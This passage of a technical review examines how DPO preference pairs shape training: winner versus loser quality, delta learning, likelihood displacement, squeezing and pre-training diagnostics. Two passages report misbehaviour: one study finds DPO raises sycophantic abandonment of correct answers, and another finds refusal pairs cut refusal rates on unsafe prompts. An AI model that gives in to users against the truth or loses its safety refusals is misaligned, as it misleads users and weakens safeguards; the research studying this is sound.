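| High | Worst | 5.3 | 30.9 | 17.4 |
| Medium | Worst | 4.4 | 26.7 | 17.0 |
| Low | Worst | 3.6 | 25.8 | 15.2 |

On UltraFeedback, improving the winner from low to best added 10.7 points, while worsening the loser from high to worst added only 2.9. A better winner also widens the gap between winner and loser, but the gap can't explain the result, because the best–high pairs had the narrowest gap and still beat the low–worst pairs by 7.8 points.

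In a second experiment on UltraFeedback, Pan and colleagues separated the two factors more carefully. They built four datasets with wide or narrow gaps between winner and loser and better or worse winners, then made two more by keeping the winners and replacing the losers.

| Dataset | Winner's average reward | Average gap | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better winners, wide gap | −2.98 | 3.54 | 33.0 |
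| The same winners with better losers | −2.98 | 1.92 | 31.6 |
| Better winners, narrow gap | −3.56 | 1.34 | 28.4 |
| The same winners with worse losers | −3.56 | 4.51 | 29.2 |
| Worse winners, wide gap | −5.15 | 3.45 | 24.3 |
| Worse winners, narrow gap | −6.59 | 1.49 | 21.3 |

With the gap held roughly constant, better winners added 8.7 points when the gap was wide and 7.1 when it was narrow. With identical winners, a wider gap added only 1.4 points in one comparison and 0.8 in the other. Per point of reward, improving the winner was worth 2.3 to 4.0 points of win rate, and widening the gap 0.3 to 0.9. (To keep the gap constant, the losers had to improve along with the winners. The tier experiment suggests that better losers did not cause the gain, since they slightly lowered the score there.)

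Under their Theorem 4.3, DPO learns the ratio between the winners' and losers' distributions, which could explain why the losers' quality has little effect. If good responses make up 5% of the losers, the ratio for those responses is the same whether the other 95% are mediocre or terrible.

One reward model set the quality tiers and measured the gaps in all of these experiments. The responses came from several models, so a higher score may partly reflect a newer model or a style that the reward model scores highly. AlpacaEval's judge may also score that style highly. Scores on the other benchmarks changed less. Between the low–worst and best–worst pairs on UltraFeedback, GSM8K rose from 79.3% to 80.4% and IFEval from 76.5% to 77.4%, although TruthfulQA rose more, from 56.1% to 62.2%.

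Scorers also disagree about which response is better. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, checked five open preference datasets with a separate reward model. Its scores matched only 70–80% of the winner labels in four of them. Pan and colleagues defend their own reward model by comparing it with a judge model on 10,000 prompts where the two disagreed. Training on the reward model's choices gave better results than training on the judge's. This supports using their reward model to build datasets, but doesn't show that its scores measure only quality.

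### Learning from two weak answers

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) propose in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that a model can learn from a pair even if SFT on the winner would make the model worse. In their view, the winner only has to be better than the loser in some informative way, and the trained model can then surpass both.

They first tested this on the number of bold section headings in a response, which is easy to count. Llama 3.2 3B used 5.9 headings on average. SFT on responses with three headings lowered this to 4.4, as expected from imitation. DPO with three-heading winners and two-heading losers raised it to 81.1, with almost every word turned into a heading. Reversing the labels lowered it to 1.1, and pairing responses with equal numbers of headings left it nearly unchanged at 6.1. The model learned from the pairs to use more headings, but not to stop at three.

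The effect also appeared with general quality, but was much smaller. DPO raised Llama 3.1 8B's average over eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 64.3 when the winners were its own answers and the losers came from a 3B model in the same family. Reversing the labels lowered the average to 63.2, and SFT on the 8B model's own answers lowered it to 62.7.

In a larger test, Geng and colleagues replaced the preference data of Tülu 3. The original recipe chose winners from strong models, some with more than 70 billion parameters, using about $10,000 of GPT-4o judgements. Their version kept the 271,000 prompts but took every winner from one small model and every loser from an even smaller one in the same family. The student was the same SFT checkpoint that Pan and colleagues used, which averaged 57.2 over 11 benchmarks.

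| Preference data | Winner model's own average | Student after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | several models | 63.0 |

These winner models were weak on average, but all three were better than the student at MATH, a set of competition problems, so some of the improvement there may have come from imitating better answers. GSM8K gives clearer evidence because Qwen 1.5B was worse than the student there. It solved 66.2% of the problems and the student solved 76.0%, but training the student to prefer Qwen 1.5B's answers over Qwen 0.5B's raised its score to 79.8%.

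Geng and colleagues then built a dataset from each of the 21 possible pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models and had GPT-4o rate the responses from 1 to 5. The student improved more as the average rating gap grew to about 0.55, after which the gains levelled off. The winner's quality mattered up to roughly the student's own level and made little difference beyond it. They compared winner models by the best result for each, which should have favoured large winners because the largest model had six partners and the 1.5B model only one. This strengthens the finding that quality beyond the student's level matters little.

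Two of the 21 datasets made the student worse. Both took winners from the 72-billion-parameter model and losers from a model with 14 or 32 billion parameters. During training, winners and losers both became less probable. Geng and colleagues suspect that the student was learning to avoid answers better than its own. If so, the loser's quality can matter a good deal when the losing answers are better than the student's.

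### Why the difference can point the right way

Geng and colleagues also prove a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression. Each model is a vector that sorts inputs into two classes, and its accuracy depends only on its angle from the correct vector. A perfect model has an angle of 0°, and a model that guesses has an angle of 90°. The student learns to prefer the labels of one teacher, $\theta_c$, to those of a weaker teacher, $\theta_r$. On average, each update moves the student in the direction

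$$\frac{\theta_c}{\lVert\theta_c\rVert} - \frac{\theta_r}{\lVert\theta_r\rVert}$$

Suppose the student is 80% accurate and the teachers are 70% and 60% accurate. Their angles from the correct direction are 36°, 54° and 72°. The better teacher's vector has a component of cos 54° = 0.59 along that direction, and the weaker teacher's has 0.31. The difference is 0.28, which is positive, so the update has a useful part even though both teachers are worse than the student.

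The rest of the update comes from the teachers' errors. This part does the most harm when it reinforces the student's own errors. That is unlikely with many dimensions, where random directions are almost perpendicular. Geng and colleagues calculate that with more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of such teacher pairs would improve this student.

But the guaranteed improvement can be tiny. If all three models' errors are perpendicular, the student's accuracy peaks at about 80.2% and would fall to 57% if training continued indefinitely. If the two teachers instead make errors in the same direction, most of those errors cancel in the subtraction, and the student could reach about 87%. This may be one reason to take the winner and loser from the same model family.

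The proof uses a simpler loss than DPO's, one that gives every pair the same weight throughout training. It therefore doesn't cover the case where learning an easy difference between the two responses reduces a pair's weight before the model has learned the useful difference.

### Whether the two results conflict

The two studies mostly agree that once the gap between winner and loser is wide enough, making the loser worse adds little, but they disagree about how much a better winner helps. They trained the same checkpoint, so their AlpacaEval 2 results are roughly comparable. Pan and colleagues' best–worst pairs raised its score from 12.7% to 36.5%, and Geng and colleagues' pairs from small Qwen models raised it from 12.2% to 36.1%. Geng and colleagues used more than six times as many prompts, but a student evidently doesn't need excellent winners to reach that score.

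Geng and colleagues also found that the winner's quality matters when the winner is well below the student's own level, so the results would be compatible if Pan and colleagues' poorer winners were that weak. Pan and colleagues don't report how the student's own answers score on their reward scale. Scoring a few hundred of them would help settle the question.

The choice of benchmark also matters. In Pan and colleagues' experiments on UltraFeedback, improving the winner from low to best quality added 10.7 points on AlpacaEval but an average of only 2.9 on the other four benchmarks. Geng and colleagues based their conclusion on an average of 11 benchmarks, in which AlpacaEval has little weight.

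Their theories conflict more directly. Pan and colleagues consider it unreasonable to expect a model to become much better than its winners. Their Theorem 4.1 states that a training step leaves a response's probability unchanged if the response could never appear in the data. The theorem assumes that each response's probability can be adjusted separately, but all of a neural network's responses depend on the same parameters. In the headings experiment, no training response had more than three headings, yet the model learned to write 81. The theorem is a reasonable warning about facts or skills missing from the data, but it doesn't rule out a model going further in a direction the data show.

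### What else the difference carries

*Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a family of large open models from the Allen Institute for AI, describes using delta learning to train a reasoning model. By that stage, more SFT on answers from Qwen3 32B made the model worse. The developers instead used those answers as winners and took the losers from Qwen3 0.6B, on 200,000 prompts. For the seven-billion-parameter version, DPO on these pairs raised the score on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition from 57.6% to 62.7% and on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, from 67.8% to 75.1%. Scores on IFEval and MATH each fell by two points. The results show that a pair can help after imitating its winner has stopped helping, though they don't test weak winners, because Qwen3 32B was a strong model.

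If the winner always comes from one model and the loser from another, the pair also has a distribution gap, even without any ground truth. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, work out how much a single feature gives away. If the winner's model shows the feature in a share $p_c$ of its responses and the loser's model in a share $p_r$, someone who looks only at that feature can pick the winner with accuracy

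$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,\lvert p_c - p_r \rvert$$

For example, if one model uses bullet points in 80% of its responses and the other in 30%, bullet points alone are enough to identify the winner 75% of the time. Collecting more pairs from the same two models doesn't lower that rate.

Curci and colleagues compared pairs from two fixed models with data in which a judge had ranked responses from many models. The judged data raised OLMo 2 1B's average over four benchmarks by 4.8 points, while the fixed-model pairs lowered it by 0.14 points on average. For two of the model pairs, they also trained a classifier on formatting features such as bold text and hash marks, but not length. On school mathematics questions, it scored a random winner above a random loser 83% of the time for one pair of models and 100% of the time for the other.

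They then drew responses from nine models and used benchmark scores instead of a judge to decide which model should win. Mid-ranking models supplied winners in some pairs and losers in others, so a model's style was a less reliable clue to which response had won. Three of the four trained models improved more than with fixed pairs (Gemma 2 2B gained 2.0 points instead of 0.8), but all four still did worse than with the judged data.

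These findings conflict with Geng and colleagues' result for OLMo 2 7B, where pairs from two small Qwen models matched the original judged data, at 55.0 against 54.8. The studies used different student sizes, source models and benchmarks, so it's hard to tell which difference explains the conflict. A practical compromise may be to combine both kinds of data, as *Olmo 3* did for its non-reasoning model, where each kind provided some benefit beyond the other.

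Useful differences between winner and loser can come with unwanted ones. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. For Olmo 3 7B, the rate rose from 12% to 32% after DPO. Training only on the pairs from Qwen3 32B and 0.6B raised it to 35%, and training on those pairs with the labels reversed lowered it to 0.6%.

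None of the training examples showed a model giving in like this, but Qwen3 32B does it 22.5 times as often as Qwen3 0.6B. Across 15 other runs with different pairs of source models, the log of the ratio between the two models' rates predicted the student's rate well. SFT on the same winners raised the rate less than half as much as DPO did. These results support the central claim of delta learning, that the student learns the difference between its sources. They also mean a developer should compare two models' bad habits before pairing them.

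### Pairs from another kind of model

A model's own samples avoid some of these problems and may also suit it better. Zhang and colleagues tested this in speech restoration with three models: one that generates speech token by token, one that fills in masked tokens and one that uses flow matching. They built about 3,000 pairs from each model's outputs, using the same damaged recordings and the same four metrics, and trained every model on every set. The table shows predicted listening quality out of five.

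| Model trained | Before | Pairs from token-by-token model | Pairs from masked-token model | Pairs from flow model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token by token | 4.535 | 4.867 | 4.604 | 4.783 |
| Masked tokens | 4.346 | 4.321 | 4.652 | 4.468 |
| Flow matching | 4.184 | 4.473 | 4.269 | 4.645 |

Each model gained most from its own pairs, which gave the best result in 15 of 18 comparisons across three models and six metrics. Pairs from other models sometimes lowered scores. The masked-token model's score for content preservation fell from 0.822 to 0.809 with the token-by-token model's pairs and to 0.802 with the flow model's, but rose to 0.825 with its own.

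Here the source seems to have mattered more than the winner's quality. The token-by-token model had better listening quality than the flow model before training, so its winners were probably better too, but the flow model still learned more from its own winners.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that each architecture has its own direction of improvement. To measure this direction, they converted winners and losers into vectors with a speech-recognition network, subtracted each loser's vector from its winner's, and calculated the average cosine similarity between these differences. A cosine of 1 means two differences point in the same direction, and 0 means they are perpendicular.

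| | Token by token | Masked tokens | Flow matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token by token | 0.0075 | 0.0018 | 0.0072 |
| Masked tokens | 0.0018 | 0.0045 | 0.0005 |
| Flow matching | 0.0072 | 0.0005 | 0.0102 |

Pairs from the same model were more alike than pairs from different models, as the hypothesis predicts. The token-by-token and flow models also had similar directions and learned fairly well from each other's pairs. But even the highest similarity, 0.0102, corresponds to an angle of 89.4°, so any two pairs have almost nothing in common by this measure. A tiny shared component can still add up over thousands of pairs, but these numbers are weak evidence for a distinct direction. The experiment also had only one model of each kind, so it can't separate the effect of architecture from the simpler effect of training a model on its own samples.

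### Adding some of the model's own samples

In language models, researchers have more often compared on-policy and off-policy data. Pan and colleagues cite a 2024 study which found that a mismatch between the preference data and the starting model hurts DPO more than PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. They also cite reports that too much on-policy data can make training unstable, so they tested small amounts of it.

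For 10% or 20% of the UltraFeedback prompts, they drew eight responses from the starting checkpoint and kept the one with the highest reward. If it scored above the existing winner, it became the new winner and the old winner became the loser. Otherwise, it replaced the old loser.

| Existing winners | On-policy share | AlpacaEval 2 (%) | GSM8K (%) | TruthfulQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best tier | 0% | 34.5 | 80.8 | 58.6 |
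| Best tier | 10% | 39.4 | 82.2 | 56.7 |
| Best tier | 20% | 39.2 | 81.9 | 56.4 |
| Medium tier | 10% | 27.7 | 80.0 | 56.2 |
| Medium tier | 20% | 27.4 | 79.6 | 56.2 |

With the best winners, changing a tenth of the pairs added 4.9 points on AlpacaEval, and changing a fifth did no better. With poorer winners, Pan and colleagues report a much smaller gain of up to 1.9 points, but they measure it against the low–worst pairs, which scored 25.8%. The winners' average reward in these runs matches the medium tier, which scored 26.7% without on-policy data, so the gain was probably about one point.

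They conclude that on-policy data helps when the winners are good but can't make up for poor ones. That is plausible, but the procedure changed more than the source of the samples. Each new loser was either the best of eight samples or a former winner, so the losers were probably unusually strong. Replacing the same pairs with pairs from another model that are equally close in quality would show whether it matters that the samples came from the student.

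Other comparisons give different results depending on which side of the pair changes. Huang and Goyal's small Llama model and the models in the safety study did better with pairs of their own samples, whereas Cai and colleagues' coding model did better with losers from a much smaller model. A model's own samples seem to be a good default when both outputs come from the same source, but they are not always the best losers to pair with a strong outside winner.

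### What an outside winner can add

Ranking can't select an answer the model never produces. If a model asked for the capital of Australia answers "Canberra" once in a million attempts and "Sydney" otherwise, "Canberra" will almost never be the winner in pairs of the model's own samples. Taking the winner from an outside source can make "Canberra" the winner in every pair.

The outside source doesn't have to be better overall. Qwen 2.5 3B was about as good as Geng and colleagues' student on average, but it solved 63.1% of the MATH problems, compared with the student's 31.2%. After training on Qwen's answers, the student solved 42.6%. When Llama 3.1 8B was trained to prefer its own answers to a weaker model's, its MATH score rose only from 43.0% to 43.5%. This comparison is rough because the students and the amounts of data differed.

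An outside winner can let the model improve beyond what its own samples would allow, but training with the DPO loss doesn't guarantee that improvement. To go from one in a million to a 50% chance of answering "Canberra", the model would have to raise that answer's log-probability by about 13. With $\beta = 0.1$, this adds 1.3 to the margin, and the pair would still have 43% of its starting weight. The model can get the same margin by lowering the log-probability of the pair's "Sydney" answer by 13. "Canberra" would then stay at one in a million, and "Sydney" would stay likely in some other wording. Something similar may have happened in Vu and colleagues' experiment, where the winning recordings became less probable.

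## Reading the training curves and testing pairs before training

The DPO loss can fall while winners become less probable, so a developer has to log more than the loss to know what training is doing. Some problems are also visible in the pairs before training starts.

### What to log

| Quantity | What it measures | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Training win rate | Share of pairs with a positive margin | How large the margins are |
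| Implicit margin | How far the model has moved towards the winner relative to the loser | Which of the two moved |
| Loss | How much weight the pairs have left | Whether the remaining updates are useful |
| Log-probabilities of winners and losers, separately | Which side moved, and in which direction | Which other outputs gained or lost |

Hugging Face's trainer logs all of these. None of them measures what the model now generates, so a developer also needs to sample from the model regularly.

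The training win rate alone gives little information, as two made-up runs of 1,000 pairs show. In both runs, 999 pairs have a positive margin and one has a margin of −1, perhaps because its label is wrong.

| | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| Margin on the 999 pairs | 0.2 | 6 |
| Training win rate | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Average loss | 0.60 | 0.0038 |
| Average weight | 0.45 | 0.0032 |
| Share of all weight on the one wrong pair | 0.16% | 23% |

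Run A still has 90% of its starting weight, and run B has less than 1%. The win rate does not show that nearly a quarter of run B's remaining training signal comes from the one pair it ranks wrongly. If that pair is mislabelled, further training mostly teaches the model the wrong preference.

The 99.9% in Tian and colleagues' ground-truth run could belong to either kind of run, but the loss would tell them apart. The loss on a pair is $-\log\sigma(m)$ and its weight is $1-\sigma(m)$, so

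$$\text{weight} = 1 - e^{-\text{loss}}$$

A loss of 0.69 gives a weight of 0.5, and a loss of 0.01 gives a weight of 0.01. Because the curve bends downwards, applying the formula to the average loss over many pairs gives an upper limit on their average weight. An average loss of 0.01 therefore means the average weight is at most 0.01.

The average margin is less reliable. If half of the pairs have a margin of 0.1 and half have 11.9, the average margin is 6, close to that of run B, but the average weight is 0.24, about 75 times as high as in run B. A histogram of margins avoids this problem.

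How to read the training win rate also depends on whether the model has already trained on the pairs. A win rate of 100% on a first pass means that the model has learned a difference the pairs share, but on a second pass it may only mean that the model has memorised them. In *3D-Properties*, Yan, Miao and colleagues (2025) trained a model on mathematics pairs for two passes. In the second pass the loss was very small and the training win rate reached 100%, which they attribute to overfitting.

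### How winners lose probability

Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, trace the problem to the loss, which depends only on the margin and so doesn't determine how probable either output should be. They call this likelihood underdetermination. Both outputs start far more probable than meaningless text, and both can become less probable as the model loses some of what it learned earlier. Once the margin is large, the weight is close to zero, so the loss does almost nothing to make the winner more probable again.

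*Unintentional Unalignment* uses the term "likelihood displacement" for a drop in the winners' average log-probability during training, even as the loss goes down. It demonstrates the effect with one prompt and single-token answers. When OLMo 1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as little as 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the tokens whose probability rose most.

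A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose the model scores each word by multiplying a number for its internal state by a number for the word, and that the word numbers are +2 for "Yes", −2 for "No" and −3 for "Never". Raising the internal state by 1 changes the score of "No" by −2 and that of "Never" by −3, so "No" gains 1 on "Never", which lowers the loss. But the score of "Yes" rises by 2, so its odds against "No" rise by a factor of $e^4$, or about 55. This happens because the numbers for "No" and "Never" are so similar that subtracting the second from the first gives +1, which has the same sign as the number for "Yes". Real models use thousands of numbers per word, and training adjusts those too, but the theory in *Unintentional Unalignment* has the same form.

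Displacement is sometimes harmless. When Llama 3 8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but the notable gains went to other spellings of "yes". In safety training, displacement was harmful. The researchers drew two answers per unsafe prompt from Llama 3 8B Instruct and labelled refusals as better, but more than 70% of the pairs contrasted one refusal with another. Training reduced the model's refusal rate on these prompts from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma 2B's from 80.5% to 54.8%. Building pairs from a model's own samples therefore does not prevent displacement, and may make it more likely if the samples are too similar.

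### The squeezing effect

Another mechanism affects pairs whose outputs are quite different. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, call it the squeezing effect. It comes from the softmax, the function that converts a model's scores into probabilities that sum to one. Lowering the probability of one output changes the probabilities of all the others, and the most probable output gains the most.

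In this made-up example, a model assigns probabilities to four possible tokens. The table shows the result of one training step against token D, which was already unlikely, and of an equal step against token A, the most likely token. Each step adds every token's probability to its own score and also subtracts 1 from the score of the token being trained against.

| Token | Before | After a step against D | After a step against A |
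|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.800 | 0.890 | 0.743 |
| B | 0.150 | 0.087 | 0.198 |
| C | 0.040 | 0.021 | 0.047 |
| D | 0.010 | 0.002 | 0.011 |

D had a probability of only 0.01, yet A gained 0.09, nearly all of it from B and C, which the update did not target. When the loser was A, every other token gained probability. Ren and Sutherland prove for a simple classifier that the loser always becomes less probable and that the most probable of the other outputs always becomes more probable. The effect on the remaining outputs is a tendency, strongest when the model is already confident and the loser is improbable.

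They then looked for the effect in Pythia and Qwen models, using 5,000 pairs from public datasets. During DPO, the log-probabilities of winners, losers, paraphrases of both and unrelated sentences all fell. The log-probability of the model's own top choice at each token rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes. Those top choices don't necessarily form a good answer, and a model that gives them too much probability may start to repeat itself. This curve is worth logging because it can show where the missing probability went.

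Later work finds the same pattern using other methods. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) finds squeezing in models that process images and text when the loser is an "easy negative", because the loser's gradient remains large and noisy although the loss is small. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes squeezing to updates against losers, which grow fastest in the directions where the loss curves most sharply. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) argues that on-policy losers reduce squeezing because the model gives them a fairly high probability.

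By this argument, pairing a ground-truth winner with a self-generated loser should be fairly safe, since the loser starts out probable. The main risk is that the winner, a recording or written answer, is improbable under the reference model. Many of its tokens are then in the position of B or C, and they become less likely whenever updates squeeze probability towards the model's most probable tokens. Training also pushes the winner's probability up directly, but that push weakens as the pair's weight falls. The loser doesn't stay probable either. In Vu and colleagues' speech model, training cut the probability of a typical loser token to about a quarter of its starting value. Repeated updates against such tokens may strengthen the squeeze, though this is an inference that training with freshly generated losers would test.

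The four-token example leaves out the winner's push. At the first token where winner and loser differ, the two pushes act on the same probabilities and their side effects cancel, leaving only a higher score for the winner's token and a lower one for the loser's. At later tokens, the two responses have different preceding text, so the side effects cancel only partly. Ren and Sutherland leave this interaction to future work, and it may explain why the winners' probabilities fall in some runs and rise in others.

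### Four combinations of winner and loser

Yan and colleagues give a third account of falling winners. They differentiate the DPO loss with respect to the two probabilities, $p_w$ and $p_l$, and find that

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}/\partial p_l}{\partial \mathcal{L}/\partial p_w} = -\frac{p_w}{p_l}$$

As the loser's probability approaches zero, its gradient grows without limit while the winner's vanishes. This imbalance should produce three results, called the "3D-properties": a drastic drop in the losers' probability, degradation of learning into merely suppressing losers, and dispersion of probability to outputs outside the dataset. A small network with four prompts and ten possible responses behaved this way. The winners' probability rose at first, then fell, and the two responses that appeared in no pair became more likely.

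The imbalance is smaller than the formula makes it look. If the loser's probability is a hundredth of the winner's, its gradient is a hundred times as large, but a 1% change in either probability affects the loss equally because the two log-probabilities always have the same weight. Yan and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that the gradients for single tokens are similar in size for winners and losers.

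Their experiments on real models are more informative. They trained Baichuan2-33B on 5,826 mathematics problems with each combination of sources. "Own" samples are those GPT-4 judged the best or worst of eight. The scores are the share of answers with full marks for both reasoning and result.

| Winner | Loser | Winner's log-probability per token | Loser's log-probability per token | MATH (%) | SuperCLUE-Math (%) |
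|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | | | 25.7 | 79.5 |
| Own | Own | −0.360 → −0.363 | −0.363 → −0.367 | 29.9 | 80.2 |
| Dataset solution | Own | −1.431 → −1.273 | −0.353 → −0.425 | 29.2 | 72.2 |
| Own | Qwen 7B | −0.346 → −0.344 | −1.120 → −1.433 | 28.2 | 74.8 |
| Dataset solution | Qwen 7B | −1.284 → −1.227 | −1.145 → −1.223 | 28.6 | 80.2 |

When dataset solutions were the winners and the model's own samples were the losers, the winners became more probable, unlike Vu and colleagues' recordings, but the model still lost seven points on SuperCLUE-Math, a test from outside the training data. In the best run, both winners and losers became slightly less probable. So a rise or slight fall in the winners' probability isn't enough to tell whether a run is working.

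The margins differ far more than the scores. If every answer had 300 tokens, the run with dataset winners and the model's own losers would end with a margin of about 7 at $\beta = 0.1$. The best run would end with a margin of about 0.03, so its pairs would keep almost all of their initial weight in the gradient.

Yan and colleagues conclude that how fast the losers fall determines the damage. Pairs of the model's own samples fit this conclusion, with the smallest fall and the best results. The other combinations fit it less well. On the 13-billion-parameter version, the losers fell less when dataset winners were paired with Qwen losers than with Baichuan losers, but the model scored lower on both tests.

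*Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) gives another reason to track the winner and loser separately. It splits the DPO update into a part from the winner and a part from the loser. Early in training, the winner's part moves the model towards the intended behaviour and the loser's part works against it. Later, the loser's part helps on data unlike the training set. A fall in the loser's probability may therefore mean different things early and late in a run.

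### Why the training win rate predicts the judged win rate poorly

In 2024, Angelica Chen and colleagues measured how often preference-trained models give the winner a higher probability than the loser. This ranking accuracy was below 60% for most of the models on common datasets. The researchers also trained Pythia 2.8B with DPO and tracked the pairs that the reference model had ranked wrongly. DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of these pairs when the validation loss reached its lowest point.

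They derive how low the loss must go to correct a pair. If the reference model's log-probability is higher for the loser by $c$, the trained model ranks the pair correctly only when

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} \le -\log\sigma(\beta c)$$

For a ground-truth winner, $c$ can be very large. In Yan and colleagues' data, dataset solutions started at an average log-probability of −1.43 per token and the model's own samples at −0.35, so $c$ is about 324 over 300 tokens. With $\beta = 0.1$, the loss would have to fall to about $10^{-14}$ before the model found the winner more probable, and no run will reach that. A model could therefore have a training win rate of 100% on such pairs and still find its own answer more probable in every one. That isn't necessarily a failure, because no single long answer is likely anyway, and Chen and colleagues don't recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality.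 But it does make the training win rate a poor description of the model's behaviour.

Ranking accuracy and a judged win rate on 500 responses rose together early in training. As the model moved further from the reference model, ranking accuracy kept rising while the judged win rate fell. The loss on test pairs was still falling at that point, so ordinary early stopping would not have caught the drop in win rate.

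*Preference learning made easy* attributes this partly to outputs that aren't in any training pair. These count towards the judged win rate but not the loss. Suppose a model has three possible outputs, and a judge always prefers the first to the second and the second to the third. The training pair contains only the first two.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Winner | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Loser | 0.5 | 0.1 |
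| Worse output, in no pair | 0.2 | 0.7 |

The winner's probability has fallen by a third and the loser's by four-fifths, so the margin is positive, the training win rate is 100%, and with $\beta = 0.1$ the loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.63. The model's judged win rate against its version from before training is 28.5%, counting each tie as half a win.

Drawing fresh pairs from the current model reduces the mismatch between loss and win rate but doesn't remove it. The DPO loss measures how well the implicit rewards predict the labels, and a model can improve its predictions without winning more often. The paper therefore advises developers to choose checkpoints by judged win rate rather than loss.

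### Checks before a full run

Four quick checks can show whether a set of pairs is likely to teach a model to recognise the source of an output instead of its quality. Some are based on published research, but their use as a routine test before training is an inference from the evidence, and nobody has established pass marks.

One check is to train a simple classifier to pick the ground truth from each pair, using word counts, codec-token counts or embeddings, and test it on unseen prompts. With 1,000 test pairs, guessing would give 50% accuracy, plus or minus about 3 points. Wang and colleagues used a linear classifier this way to compare finished datasets. High accuracy alone is ambiguous because the ground truth may be better. Testing the classifier on pairs where the quality metric prefers the model's sample should help resolve this, though that is an inference. If the classifier still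 picks the ground truth in those pairs, it has learned to recognise the source.

A length-only baseline guesses the winner of each pair from length alone, first by always choosing the longer output, then by always choosing the shorter. If either rule is right 80% of the time, the model can learn most of the labels from length. The test takes a minute and needs no model. The case for using it is an inference, though the length biases in preference data clearly support it.

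DPO's loss already requires log-probabilities from the reference model, so computing them before training adds little work. It is useful to compare winners and losers both per token and in total. In Yan and colleagues' data, the per-token gap was 1.08 when the winner was a dataset solution and the loser was the model's own sample, but only 0.003 when both were the model's own samples. A gap as wide as 1.08 suggests that probability alone would identify most winners. The total gives the $c$ in Chen and colleagues' formula, which they propose for finding hard pairs without training. Deleting every improbable winner would be a mistake, because some contain the facts or skills that the model lacks.

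For pairs that are too similar, *Unintentional Unalignment* provides a better test, the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Add up the model's internal vectors at each token of the winner to get $h_w$, do the same for the loser to get $h_l$, and compute

$$\text{CHES} = h_w \cdot h_l - \lVert h_w \rVert^2$$

A high score predicts that the winner will lose probability during training. The researchers trained models on groups of 512 UltraFeedback pairs with different scores, and the higher the scores, the more the winners' probability fell. Edit distance did not predict the fall. Computing the score takes only one pass of the model over the data, but longer losers tend to raise it, so a developer who filters pairs by score needs to correct for length.

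**Held-out pairs of the model's own samples.** One check is to rank several hundred pairs of self-generated samples with a trusted metric, keep them out of training, and run DPO on the ground-truth pairs for a few dozen updates before measuring the win rate and margins on the held-out pairs. Both samples in each pair come from the same source, so if the model has learned only to recognise the source, its win rate should stay near 50%. This is probably the most direct of the four checks, but it is an inference, not published practice.

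The margins matter as well as the win rate. In the earlier two-feature example, the ground-truth run would rank every pair of the model's own samples correctly after 20 steps, but with a margin of only 0.058, compared with 0.80 for the run on ranked pairs. A short run on ranked pairs is therefore a good control. It also shows how much of the metric's ranking a model can learn, since some of the metric's labels will be wrong.

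### From symptom to test

| Symptom | Likely cause | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate near 100% within a few dozen updates, loss still above 0.5 | One shared difference, but most of the weight remains | Margins on held-out pairs of own samples |
| Win rate near 100%, loss near zero | An easy difference has used up the weight | Source classifier and length-only baseline |
| High win rate on ground-truth pairs, about 50% on pairs of own samples | The model has learned the source | Short control run on ranked samples |
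| Win rate jumps to 100% on the second pass, held-out win rate flat | Memorised pairs | Judged win rate of the checkpoint after one pass |
| Winners and losers both fall, the model's top choices become more probable | Squeezing | Read new samples for repetition; check the losers' log-probabilities |
| Winners fall, and the two outputs in each pair are much alike | Likelihood displacement | CHES scores; read new samples to see what has gained |
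| Held-out loss falls, judged win rate falls too | The model has moved too far from the reference model | Judge earlier checkpoints |
| Win rate stays near 50%, loss stays near 0.69 | Random labels, near-identical pairs or too low a learning rate | Relabel a sample by hand; try to overfit 20 pairs |

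## Ways to use ground truth without making the pair too easy

A developer whose only good outputs are a few thousand human recordings or written answers can use them as references for ranking the model's own samples, rather than as winners. If the human outputs are the winners, the developer can change the pairs so that less of the difference between winner and loser comes from one being human and the other generated, or change the loss so that an easy difference does less damage.

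### Revising the model's own answer

*Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes Contrastive Learning from AI Revisions (CLAIR), in which the model in training writes the losing answer and a stronger model edits it to produce the winner. The stronger model is instructed to make the answer clearer, more correct and more engaging, and to copy everything that doesn't need correction. One revision, for example, changed a count of Parisian restaurants from two to three and kept most of the text. The winner shares much of the loser's layout and phrasing, so these are less useful for telling the two apart.

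They tested the idea on Llama 3 8B Instruct, using about 30,000 UltraFeedback prompts and GPT-4 Turbo as editor, judge and outside writer. Each cell in the table gives the average change over 18 checkpoints on the June 2024 and August 2024 versions of MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers. APO-zero is an alternative to the DPO loss, explained below.

| Winner | Loser | Tokens in common | DPO | APO-zero |
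|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revised own answer | Own answer | 43% | −1.7, +2.8 | +2.9, +4.4 |
| Better of two own answers | Worse of the two | 39% | +0.6, +2.7 | 0.0, +2.2 |
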